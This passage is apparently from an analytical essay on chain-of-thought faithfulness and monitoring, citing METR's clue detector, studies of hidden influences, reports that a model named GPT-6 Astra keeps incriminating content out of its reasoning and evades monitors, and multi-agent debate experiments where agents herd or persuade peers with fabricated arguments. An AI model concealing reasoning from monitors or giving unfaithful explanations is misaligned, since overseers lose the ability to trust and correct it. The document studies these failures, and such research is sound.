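METR judged the chains of thought by two standards. A chain of thought is strictly faithful if it acknowledges using the clue. It is faithful in the relaxed sense if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step in working it out. METR illustrates the difference with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2":

| What the chain of thought contains | Strictly faithful? | Faithful in the relaxed sense? |
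|---|---|---|
| It says that an image in the prompt suggests 23 | Yes | Yes |
| It multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, but says the idea came from a dream | No | Yes |
| It credits 23 to divine inspiration and shows no working | No | No |

The second text misstates where the numbers came from, but a reader who knows that the maths problem contains no 7, 8 or 2 can tell that the model got them from somewhere else.

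Another language model, OpenAI's o3, applied both standards. By the strict one, the models weren't reliably faithful even on difficult clues. By the relaxed one, each was faithful more than 97% of the time on clues that it solved at most 70% of the time without reasoning. METR's researchers read the runs on these clues that o3 had called unfaithful, and rejected about 80% of its verdicts. Among 21,272 runs in which the clue required written reasoning, they found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Even in those three, the model may have solved the maths problem, since it could fail ten attempts and still succeed on another.

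The result makes sense because a model has to write out its reasoning when it can't work out a clue otherwise. However, the 21,272 runs are weaker evidence than they seem. On average, only about 55 clues required written reasoning, many of them were similar, and METR repeated each one across models, prompts and about 100 maths problems.

### Finding the clue without seeing it

The faithfulness judge was told about the clue. METR also built a detector, again using o3, that received only the maths problem, the chain of thought and the answer. It classified whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue.

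METR told the detector to look for calculations unrelated to the problem, a switch to a simpler problem, an answer checked against a number from elsewhere, and an answer with no derivation. In one example, a model looks for the largest prime between 288 and 298. It rules out several numbers, then solves 3x + 14 = 893 and answers 293. The answer is right, but nothing in the problem suggests the equation. METR also told the detector not to treat advanced theorems and obscure formulas as suspicious if they were relevant to the problem.

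For comparison, METR gave the models problems without a clue, choosing ones they had solved at least once in ten attempts. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 32 of the 846 clean runs (3.8%). Twelve of these false alarms came from one prompt that asked the model to think like a caveman, so an unusual style can look like evidence of a clue.

The detector caught about 99% of runs even with trivial clues, which the models often failed to mention. A model can use a trivial clue without writing anything, but it still hasn't done the work that the maths problem requires. The detector probably caught these runs because that work was missing.

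In most of its misses, the detector detected that the model was solving a different problem but did not count this as using a clue, because the two problems were unrelated. Missing information had little to do with these misses. They resemble what Anwar and colleagues call elicitation error, which can arise when the definition of what a monitor should look for is ambiguous.

These rates probably overstate how well the detector would do elsewhere. METR points out that the runs with and without clues came from different prompts, and that the prompts for clue use often produced odd reasoning that was easy to spot. The difficulty of the problems may also have helped the detector, because the models could solve those in the clean runs but not the others.

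### What a flag means when clue use is rare

A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.993/0.038, or about 26, for the claim that the model used a clue. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.007/0.962, or about 0.007. In either case, the probability that the model used a clue also depends on how common clue use is.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs use a clue. The detector flags 99 of those 100 runs, but it also flags 3.8% of the other 9,900, or about 376. Only about 21% of the 475 flagged runs used a clue.

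| Share of all runs that use a clue | Share of flagged runs that use one | Share of unflagged runs that use one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 74% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 21% | 0.007% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.0007% |

If 1% of runs used a clue, about four in five flags would be false. The detector would still be useful, because a developer could find nearly all the clue use by reading 475 runs instead of 10,000. If a second check had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the detector's, a run flagged by both would have used a clue with probability 87%. Running the same detector again wouldn't achieve this, because an odd style that caused one false flag would probably cause another. A better second check would be to remove the suspected clue and see whether the model can still solve the problem.

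Some influences may only rarely affect a model's decisions. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4 used clues in prompts "substantially less frequently" than earlier models. METR considers its detector accurate enough for low-stakes monitoring but not for cases where a single miss could be disastrous, such as making sure that a model never hacks into an important system.

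### Influences that leave no gap

In every run with a clue in METR's test, the model correctly answered a problem it couldn't otherwise solve. Many influences, however, only change the outcome of a close decision. METR expects that a chain of thought may not reveal simple influences, such as an applicant's membership in a protected group or a tendency to agree with the user.

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested such influences on seven reasoning models. They added an irrelevant detail to a task and selected the cases where it changed the model's behaviour. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the chain of thought, or a summary of it for the Claude models. They told the monitor which detail to look for, but not whether the model's behaviour had changed.

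| Task | Example of the added detail | Share of influenced cases the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | Critics have objected to one airline's labour practices | 16% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients or creative writing | The grader's boss wrote the essay | 57% |
| Answering hard multiple-choice questions | The right answers in the examples follow a pattern of position | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini |
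| Writing code with a free choice of library | A library has treated its contributors badly | 93% |

METR's detector did far better than this monitor did on the choice between two options, even though it had no information about what the clue was. The difference is probably due to the kind of decision. A traveller can sensibly choose either airline, and reasons such as price and timing sound the same whether or not the remark about labour practices changed the choice. Similarly, the explanations about a self-driving car that misled all five of Mayne and colleagues' predictors gave a reasonable argument against swerving.

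When an influence leaves no gap, a clean explanation gives little reassurance. Suppose the detail sways 40% of a model's choices between two options, a rate within the range Duzan and Stickland observed, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor finds nothing, the probability that the detail swayed the choice falls only from 40% to about 36%. The 93% result shows that this isn't true of every small influence. The models may have mentioned the detail more often in coding because choosing a less common library needs justifying.

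Duzan and Stickland also tested whether detection improves when a model has to reason to use the detail. Instead of stating that an airline was connected with mistreating workers, they scattered a chain of facts through the prompt. For example, one company operates the airline, another handles its baggage, and the second company has paid a fine for withholding overtime pay. For details they could rewrite this way, detection in the two-option task rose from 12% to 51%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it rose from 6% to 76%.

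This supports METR's explanation, but the monitor still missed about half of the cases. More capable models also needed longer chains before they wrote out their reasoning. Six links were enough for most of the models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. METR's near-perfect results for clues that required reasoning may therefore not hold for more capable models, which can work out harder clues without writing anything down.

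A reader who suspects that something tipped a close decision would do better to run a cue test than to study the explanation. An unsuccessful job applicant, for example, could ask for several new ratings of the same application with the suspected detail removed.

### Monitorable is not the same as faithful

METR's results with trivial clues show that a detector can identify what produced an answer from the chain of thought, even when the chain of thought does not acknowledge it. Researchers call a model's behaviour monitorable if a monitor can detect it from what the model writes. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) add that the monitor has to beat a simple baseline on new cases. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability therefore depends on who is reading and what they are looking for.

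Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two experiments. In one, language models looked for security flaws in code. Interfering with internal activity associated with identifying a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while random interference changed 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning reflected a real cause.

A jury of three other models then judged whether each analysis was correct. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, the jury's accuracy was 42%, lower than the 53% it would have scored by always saying "correct". Across three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one of the 30 it missed, a model claimed that certain characters in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. Two human reviewers rejected this claim because the functions that measure and copy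 the text all stop at the same character.

The experiment shows that a monitor can fail because it lacks the expertise to judge what it reads. It is weaker evidence that faithful reasoning can get past a monitor, because there is only partial evidence that the reasoning was faithful, and the jury was looking for mistakes rather than a hidden influence.

In the other experiment, a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option changed models' answers. A monitor that knew the right answer could tell whether the model had changed its answer in 22 of 22 cases, while seven attempts to locate a compact internal mechanism failed. But every swayed answer was the wrong option the expert supposedly endorsed, and every other answer was right, so the monitor could have told them apart from the final answer alone. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that the reasoning contributed to the monitor's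 decision. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that anyone claiming to monitor reasoning report which links between computation, text, answer and monitor they have tested.

Monitorability also depends on which text the monitor reads, because models acknowledge cues less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recommends flagging any difference between the two as a possible omission. This would produce many false alarms, because short answers leave a lot out. It would also miss cases in which neither text acknowledges the influence, which made up 11.8% of the influenced cases in that study.

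### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, and lower monitorability than Sol at most output lengths.

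When a monitor catches less misbehaviour, the absence of a flag becomes less informative, and this loss is greater than the loss for flags. Suppose that 1% of runs contain misbehaviour and that a detector like METR's catches 60% of those runs instead of 99.3%, while still flagging 3.8% of clean runs. The share of flagged runs that contain misbehaviour falls from 21% to 14%. The share of unflagged runs that contain it rises from 0.007% to about 0.4%, nearly 60 times as high. The 60% is an illustration, not a measurement of Astra.

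OpenAI cautions that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that its other evaluations suggest Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card as also reporting results from conditions in which OpenAI did nothing to change the signals available to the monitors.

OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra could have received fewer flags because it behaved better or, if the monitor relied on its chain of thought, because it revealed less there. To tell these apart, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, such as a record of the files it changed. OpenAI likewise concludes that developers need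 ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

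## Learning from many agents that share their explanations

The fourth clinic had only one report to read, but a clinic that joins a longer line could read one from every clinic ahead of it. It can learn much more from those reports than from the purchases, even if every report misstates why its clinic bought the monitor. How much more depends on whether clinics invent results and whether the results they report are independent evidence.

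### What honest reports recover from a cascade

Suppose eleven clinics decide in turn. Each sees the earlier purchases and its own trial, which is right 70% of the time, and each reports its trial to a health authority. By the eleventh clinic, about 99% of such sequences have entered a cascade, in which clinics copy earlier purchases whatever their own trials show, and 15.5% of cascades settle on the wrong option. An authority that sees only the decisions can do no better than the cascade. An authority that uses the reports and goes with the majority of the eleven trials is wrong 7.8% of the time.

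Once the cascade starts, a manager who credits her purchase to her own successful trial is wrong about her reasons, but her mistake doesn't matter to the authority, which only needs the trial result. A report that her trial failed but she bought the monitor anyway is just as informative.

The gain shrinks if managers invent results that agree with the herd. In lines where the first two clinics buy, copying starts with the third. The authority then starts out 84% confident in the monitor and has nine more reports to read. Each manager whose trial failed claims a pass with probability f, the fabrication rate.

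| Fabrication rate f | Authority wrong if it allows for invention | Authority wrong if it believes every report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 12.3% | 14.7% |
| 0.8 | 14.8% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% |

When f is 0.5, invented explanations already remove about two thirds of the gain for an authority that allows for them perfectly, and about nine tenths for one that doesn't. The first authority overrules the herd when four of the nine managers admit a failure, because it knows that others are hiding theirs. The second waits until six admit one, which rarely happens.

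If the monitor is bad and f is 0.5, about 65% of the later managers will claim a pass. An authority that believes them grows more confident that the monitor is good as more clinics report. An authority that knows f would expect 85% from a good monitor, so it eventually works out that the monitor is bad. The trusting authority makes this mistake whenever f is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

### When agents pass on only some of their reasons

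People who explain a decision rarely repeat every reason they have heard from others. In one version of Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, each agent sees all earlier decisions and learns the previous agent's evidence. Wrong cascades still form, and some last forever.

The clinic example shows how this can happen. Suppose that each clinic sees every earlier purchase but reads only the latest report, and that the first two trials pass. The third clinic buys whatever its own trial shows. The fourth declines only if the third clinic's trial and its own both failed. If the fourth buys, later clinics can infer that at least one of those two trials passed, which raises the probability that the monitor is good from 84% to 91%. A later clinic that reads about one failed trial and then has a failure of its own is still 64% confident that the monitor is good, so it buys. No clinic sees more than two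 results, so the copying continues.

Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a model of online reviews in which more precise reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely. When people learn more from others, they stop relying on their own evidence sooner, so less of that evidence reaches later people.

One remedy is to have each clinic record its result before it learns what the others decided. Some courts do something similar by having junior judges vote first, so that they can't follow their seniors. Another remedy is for each clinic to forward a running total of passes and failures. A total is as good as the full set of reports if every clinic ran its own trial, but misleading if some clinics counted the same trial.

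### Reasons show who relied on the same evidence

Suppose three clinics buy the monitor without knowing about one another's decisions. If each relied on a different trial, the purchases are evidence that the monitor passed three trials, and the probability that it is good is 93%. If two clinics relied on the same regional trial, the purchases are evidence of only two passed trials, and the probability is 84%. If all three relied on that trial, the probability is 70%. The number of purchases is the same in every case, but a reader can tell the cases apart if each clinic names the trial it used.

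For this purpose, the stated reason has to be the real one. Suppose all three clinics relied on the regional trial, but each credited the advice of a different nurse. The nurses may well have given that advice, but a reader who believes these reasons would count three separate verdicts where there was only one. The health authority avoided this problem by adding up trial results and ignoring the decisions. A reader who adds up decisions has to know what produced each one, so an unfaithful reason can mislead that reader even when it is true.

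### Paying forecasters to give their reasons

Srinivasan and colleagues work out how much a reader gains from seeing which pieces of evidence went into each forecast. They make four assumptions about forecasters who predict whether some event will happen:

- All forecasters start from the same probability.
- Each forecaster's information follows a normal distribution, with a mean that depends on whether the event will happen and a spread that does not.
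- Any two forecasters share the same fraction of their information, ρ.
- Each new forecaster adds less new information than the one before, at a rate set by a number α between 0 and 1.

Without reasons, the best a reader can do is add up the forecasters' evidence and shrink the total to allow for the overlap. If λ is the evidence in one forecast, measured as a change in the logarithm of the odds, the reader gives each of t forecasts the weight

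w = 1 / (1 + (t − 1)ρ).

When forecasters share their reasons, the reader can identify what is new in each forecast and count it in full. The table shows the expected result when ρ is 0.5 and one forecaster's evidence is set to 1 unit.

| Number of forecasters | Forecasts only | With reasons, new information runs out fast (α = 1) | With reasons, new information runs out slowly (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
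| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

Two forecasters who share half their information have 1.5 units between them, but a reader who sees only their forecasts recovers 1.33. If α is 1, a reader who sees only forecasts eventually learns as much as one who also sees the reasons, though more slowly, but if α is 0.5, no number of forecasts alone can make up for the missing reasons. Reasons add nothing when forecasters share all or none of their information, because the reader already knows how to combine the forecasts.

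Forecasters still need a motive to write their reasons down. In the proposed scheme, they arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and send a forecast to a supervisor, who then states her own probability. Once the outcome is known, the organiser pays the supervisor for the accuracy of each probability she stated, and pays each forecaster for how much his report improved her probability. A forecaster who has seen the earlier reports has already combined them with his own information, so the supervisor will adopt his number whether or not he explains it, and he has no reason to write an explanation.

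The supervisor benefits from explanations because they make later forecasts more accurate, so she commits in advance to ignoring any forecast without one. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if the payment also covers the cost of writing, honest forecasts and honest reasons are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from them while everyone else does not.

The guarantee is weaker for the reasons than for the forecasts. A forecaster loses money on average if he misstates his probability, but not if he gives false reasons for his true probability. For example, he could credit a poll when he relied on a rumour that everyone else has also heard. The supervisor would arrive at the same probability now, but the next forecaster would treat the rumour as new evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying each forecaster for the accuracy of the supervisor's later probabilities,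 so that a false reason costs him money.

Nobody had tested the scheme on real forecasters when it was published, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. The model assumes that a written reason reveals exactly which evidence a forecaster holds, but real explanations are vague and selective. It also assumes that writing reasons doesn't change a forecaster's belief. In experiments by Wilson and his colleagues, listing reasons changed the attitudes people then stated, which suggests that this assumption doesn't always hold.

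### Agents that share training instead of evidence

If two forecasters cite the same poll, a reader should count the poll once. Agreement between language models is harder to interpret, because models can give the same reason without consulting a common source. Copies of one model learned from the same text, so they tend to produce the same arguments. Models from different developers also share much of their training text. For example, five copies may all write that active fund managers can react quickly to the market, without any of them consulting data about funds.

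Suppose a model has learned in training a supporting argument for 90% of the true claims in some field and 20% of the false ones, and every copy repeats the argument it learned. One copy's argument then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for the claim, which should raise a reader's confidence in it from 50% to 82%. Four more copies giving the same argument add no evidence, so the reader should stay at 82%. A reader who mistakes the five copies for independent sources will instead use a ratio of 4.5⁵, or about 1,845, and become almost certain of the claim.

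Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to whether two models used the same evidence, and models that did use the same document can describe it in different words. A detail that a model could only have got from a particular document, such as a reading from one clinic's trial, is more useful. A reader can also ask a fresh copy of the model the same question without giving it any documents. If it gives the same reason, the reason probably came from training.

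### Five copies of one model

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what copies of a model gain from one another's reasons. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and Hao and colleagues had complete records for 1,040 of these. On each of the 1,040, every copy answered again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its first answer: reconsidering alone, seeing the other copies' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasons.

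The first condition is the important control, since a model may change its answer just because someone asks again, as GPT-4o did 37% of the time. Without this control, researchers would have credited many of those changes to the other agents.

| Condition | Accuracy of individual copies on disputed questions | Accuracy of the majority vote on all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
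| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Reconsider alone | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| See answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| See answers and reasons | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Sharing reasons made individual copies 3.7 percentage points more accurate than reconsidering alone, but it didn't make the group's answer more accurate. It turned 107 majority votes from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong, and used 57% more tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Individual gains don't always change the vote, because a copy's correction makes no difference when most of the others are already right or when the right answer remains in the minority.

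Hao and colleagues then sorted the changes by what it took to produce them. A copy counts under "seeing answers" only if it kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, and under "seeing reasons" only if it kept its answer in both other conditions. In both rows, the copy switched to an answer another copy had given.

| What it took to change the answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to a different wrong answer | Total |
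|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 | 1,923 |
| Seeing answers | 349 | 295 | 316 | 960 |
| Seeing reasons | 146 | 166 | 175 | 487 |

In the last row, slightly more copies moved away from the right answer than towards it after seeing reasons. The gap of 20 among 312 such changes could easily be due to chance, so the result is best read as no improvement. Some of the 487 changes labelled "seeing reasons" would probably have happened on a third attempt anyway, since the model changes so many answers without any new information. The people who listened to explanations of financial questions did better, because the explanations helped them accept right answers without making them more likely to accept wrong ones.

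The copies also tended to adopt whichever answer was most common. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues chose the other four answers themselves. Accuracy was 5.6% when none of the four was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. In the main experiment, among the copies that started with a wrong answer and kept it after reconsidering, nearly half saw no correct answer from the others, and only 11% saw a correct majority.

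We should expect much of this from five copies given the same question and nothing else. Each of the eleven clinics had a trial that the others lacked, and its report made that trial public. The copies of GPT-4o had no such private evidence, so reading each other's reasons could at best remind them of facts or steps they had failed to produce the first time. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against paying for identical agents to exchange reasons, but weak evidence about agents that have read different documents or run different tests.

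### Wrong reasons written to persuade

Hao and colleagues tested how models respond to bad reasons. They gave each of three models a correct answer as if it were its own, followed by another agent's wrong answer. The wrong answer appeared alone, with a claim that it was correct, with general text that solved nothing, or with a plausible but false argument about the question. The table gives the share of 500 cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

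| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A false argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o gave in to a wrong answer more often when it came with any text that looked like reasoning, even if the text had no substance. Such empty text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash more sceptical and barely affected Qwen3-Plus. All three models were most persuaded by a false argument. A model can produce a fluent false argument when it defends an answer it reached for other reasons, so an agent that rationalizes a wrong answer may mislead other agents more than one that only states it.

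These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of being swayed by wrong reasons. That choice also makes the comparison with the other two models unfair to GPT-4o. The assigned answer matched GPT-4o's real first answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. The false arguments were longer than the other texts, so length may explain part of their effect. And since every answer offered was wrong, the test can't show whether sound arguments would have persuaded the models more often than false ones, which determines how useful arguments are to them.

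GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is well behind the models released in 2026. The newer models in the table resisted wrong answers better, but this wasn't always because they were steadier. When they reconsidered MMLU-Pro questions alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The GPT-4o figures aren't a reliable guide to how other models behave.

### Herding without reasons

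*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* reports the largest recent experiment on herding among language models, in which agents did not share their reasons. Agents from 13 models chose among 48 newly generated songs, which they knew only by title and lyrics. Each agent picked four songs to read and recommended as many of the four as it liked. In some populations, agents knew nothing about earlier choices. In others, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received, sometimes with the most popular songs listed first.

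Every model's recommendations moved away from what its agents chose independently, and separate populations of the same model ended up with different favourites. In an earlier experiment of the same kind with people, later choices came closer to independent tastes in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' choices showed no such general tendency. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to recorded songs and downloaded them. Models that reason before answering herded less, and so did more capable models.

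These agents shared only counts, much like clinics that see purchases and no reports, so the result confirms that sharing decisions alone is dangerous but doesn't show that sharing reasons would remove the danger. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought mentioned the songs' popularity in every log, which hints that sharing reasons might help. If later agents could have read this, they might have discounted recommendations based partly on popularity, but the experimenters didn't test that.

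### What changes when models debate

Other researchers have let models read and respond to one another's arguments, which is called multi-agent debate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared debate with a majority vote on the first answers. They formed ten teams of three from three small models. After debate, all ten teams did worse than the vote on commonsense questions, seven on general knowledge and four on school mathematics. The largest drop was 12 percentage points, and many of the differences were small enough to be noise.

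The difference between subjects fits the fact that an agent can check another's arithmetic but can often only judge whether a commonsense argument sounds right. However, the models are old and weak by current standards, and Wynn and colleagues did not test agents reconsidering alone, so some of the damage may have come from asking them again.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested agents on logic puzzles, where every step has a definite answer. Each puzzle has knights who always tell the truth, knaves who always lie and spies who may do either, and the agents have to work out who is who. Pressure from a majority discouraged agents from correcting mistakes on their own, but teams improved most when agents changed their minds in response to valid arguments. The strength of the individual models and the variety within a team affected the results more than the order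 of discussion or whether agents could see one another's confidence.

Adding a different agent to a team helps only if it contributes something the others lack. Wynn and colleagues found that adding a weaker model often lowered a team's accuracy, while Wu and colleagues found that mixing models could help. A weak agent that makes different mistakes can still mislead a strong one that can't tell which arguments are bad.

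Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require several facts. Increasing teams from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority. One would expect this pattern from the copies of GPT-4o, since new documents bring new evidence and new agents may only repeat what the others already think.

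They also report that 94.9% of the failed debates included a failure to recover from an error. That figure isn't very informative, because a group that ends with the wrong answer has by definition failed to recover. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both sets of debates, but agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of the failures and only 20% of the successes. A quick, unexamined agreement is therefore a stronger warning sign than a mistake in an agent's reasoning.

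An agent's statement of agreement may reveal little about what it thinks. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had teams of two or three recent models discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion, and told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the team, the models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. How often they expressed agreement therefore depended mostly on the instructions, yet their final choices matched their first ones in over 90% of comparisons for every team.

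Qian's questions have no correct answers, so the models could have kept their answers either because they used good judgment or because they ignored the other agents. They might also do this only with opinions, since GPT-4o readily changed its answers to factual questions.

### Whether the exchanged reasons were faithful

None of these experiments measured whether the reasons agents exchanged had produced their answers. Hao and colleagues measured how reasons affected the agents that read them, and describe their categories as patterns in the responses. Qian states that a model's reported agreement, the tone of its reply and its change of position don't establish the reasoning behind its answer. In the herding experiment, the agents didn't exchange reasons. When an agent in these studies misled other agents, it may have accurately reported mistaken reasoning or made up a defence for an answer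 it already had, and the results look the same in both cases.

For a group trying to find the right answer, the fabrication rate would be more useful than a general faithfulness score. An experimenter could measure it by giving each agent a different document, some of which support the wrong answer, and showing some agents a majority that disagrees with their document. Because the experimenter knows what each document contains, they can count how often these agents report it accurately and how often they alter it to suit the majority. Comparing groups that exchange only answers, groups that exchange the agents' own reports, and groups that exchange the documents themselves would then show how much of the evidence missing from the answers is recovered by the reports.
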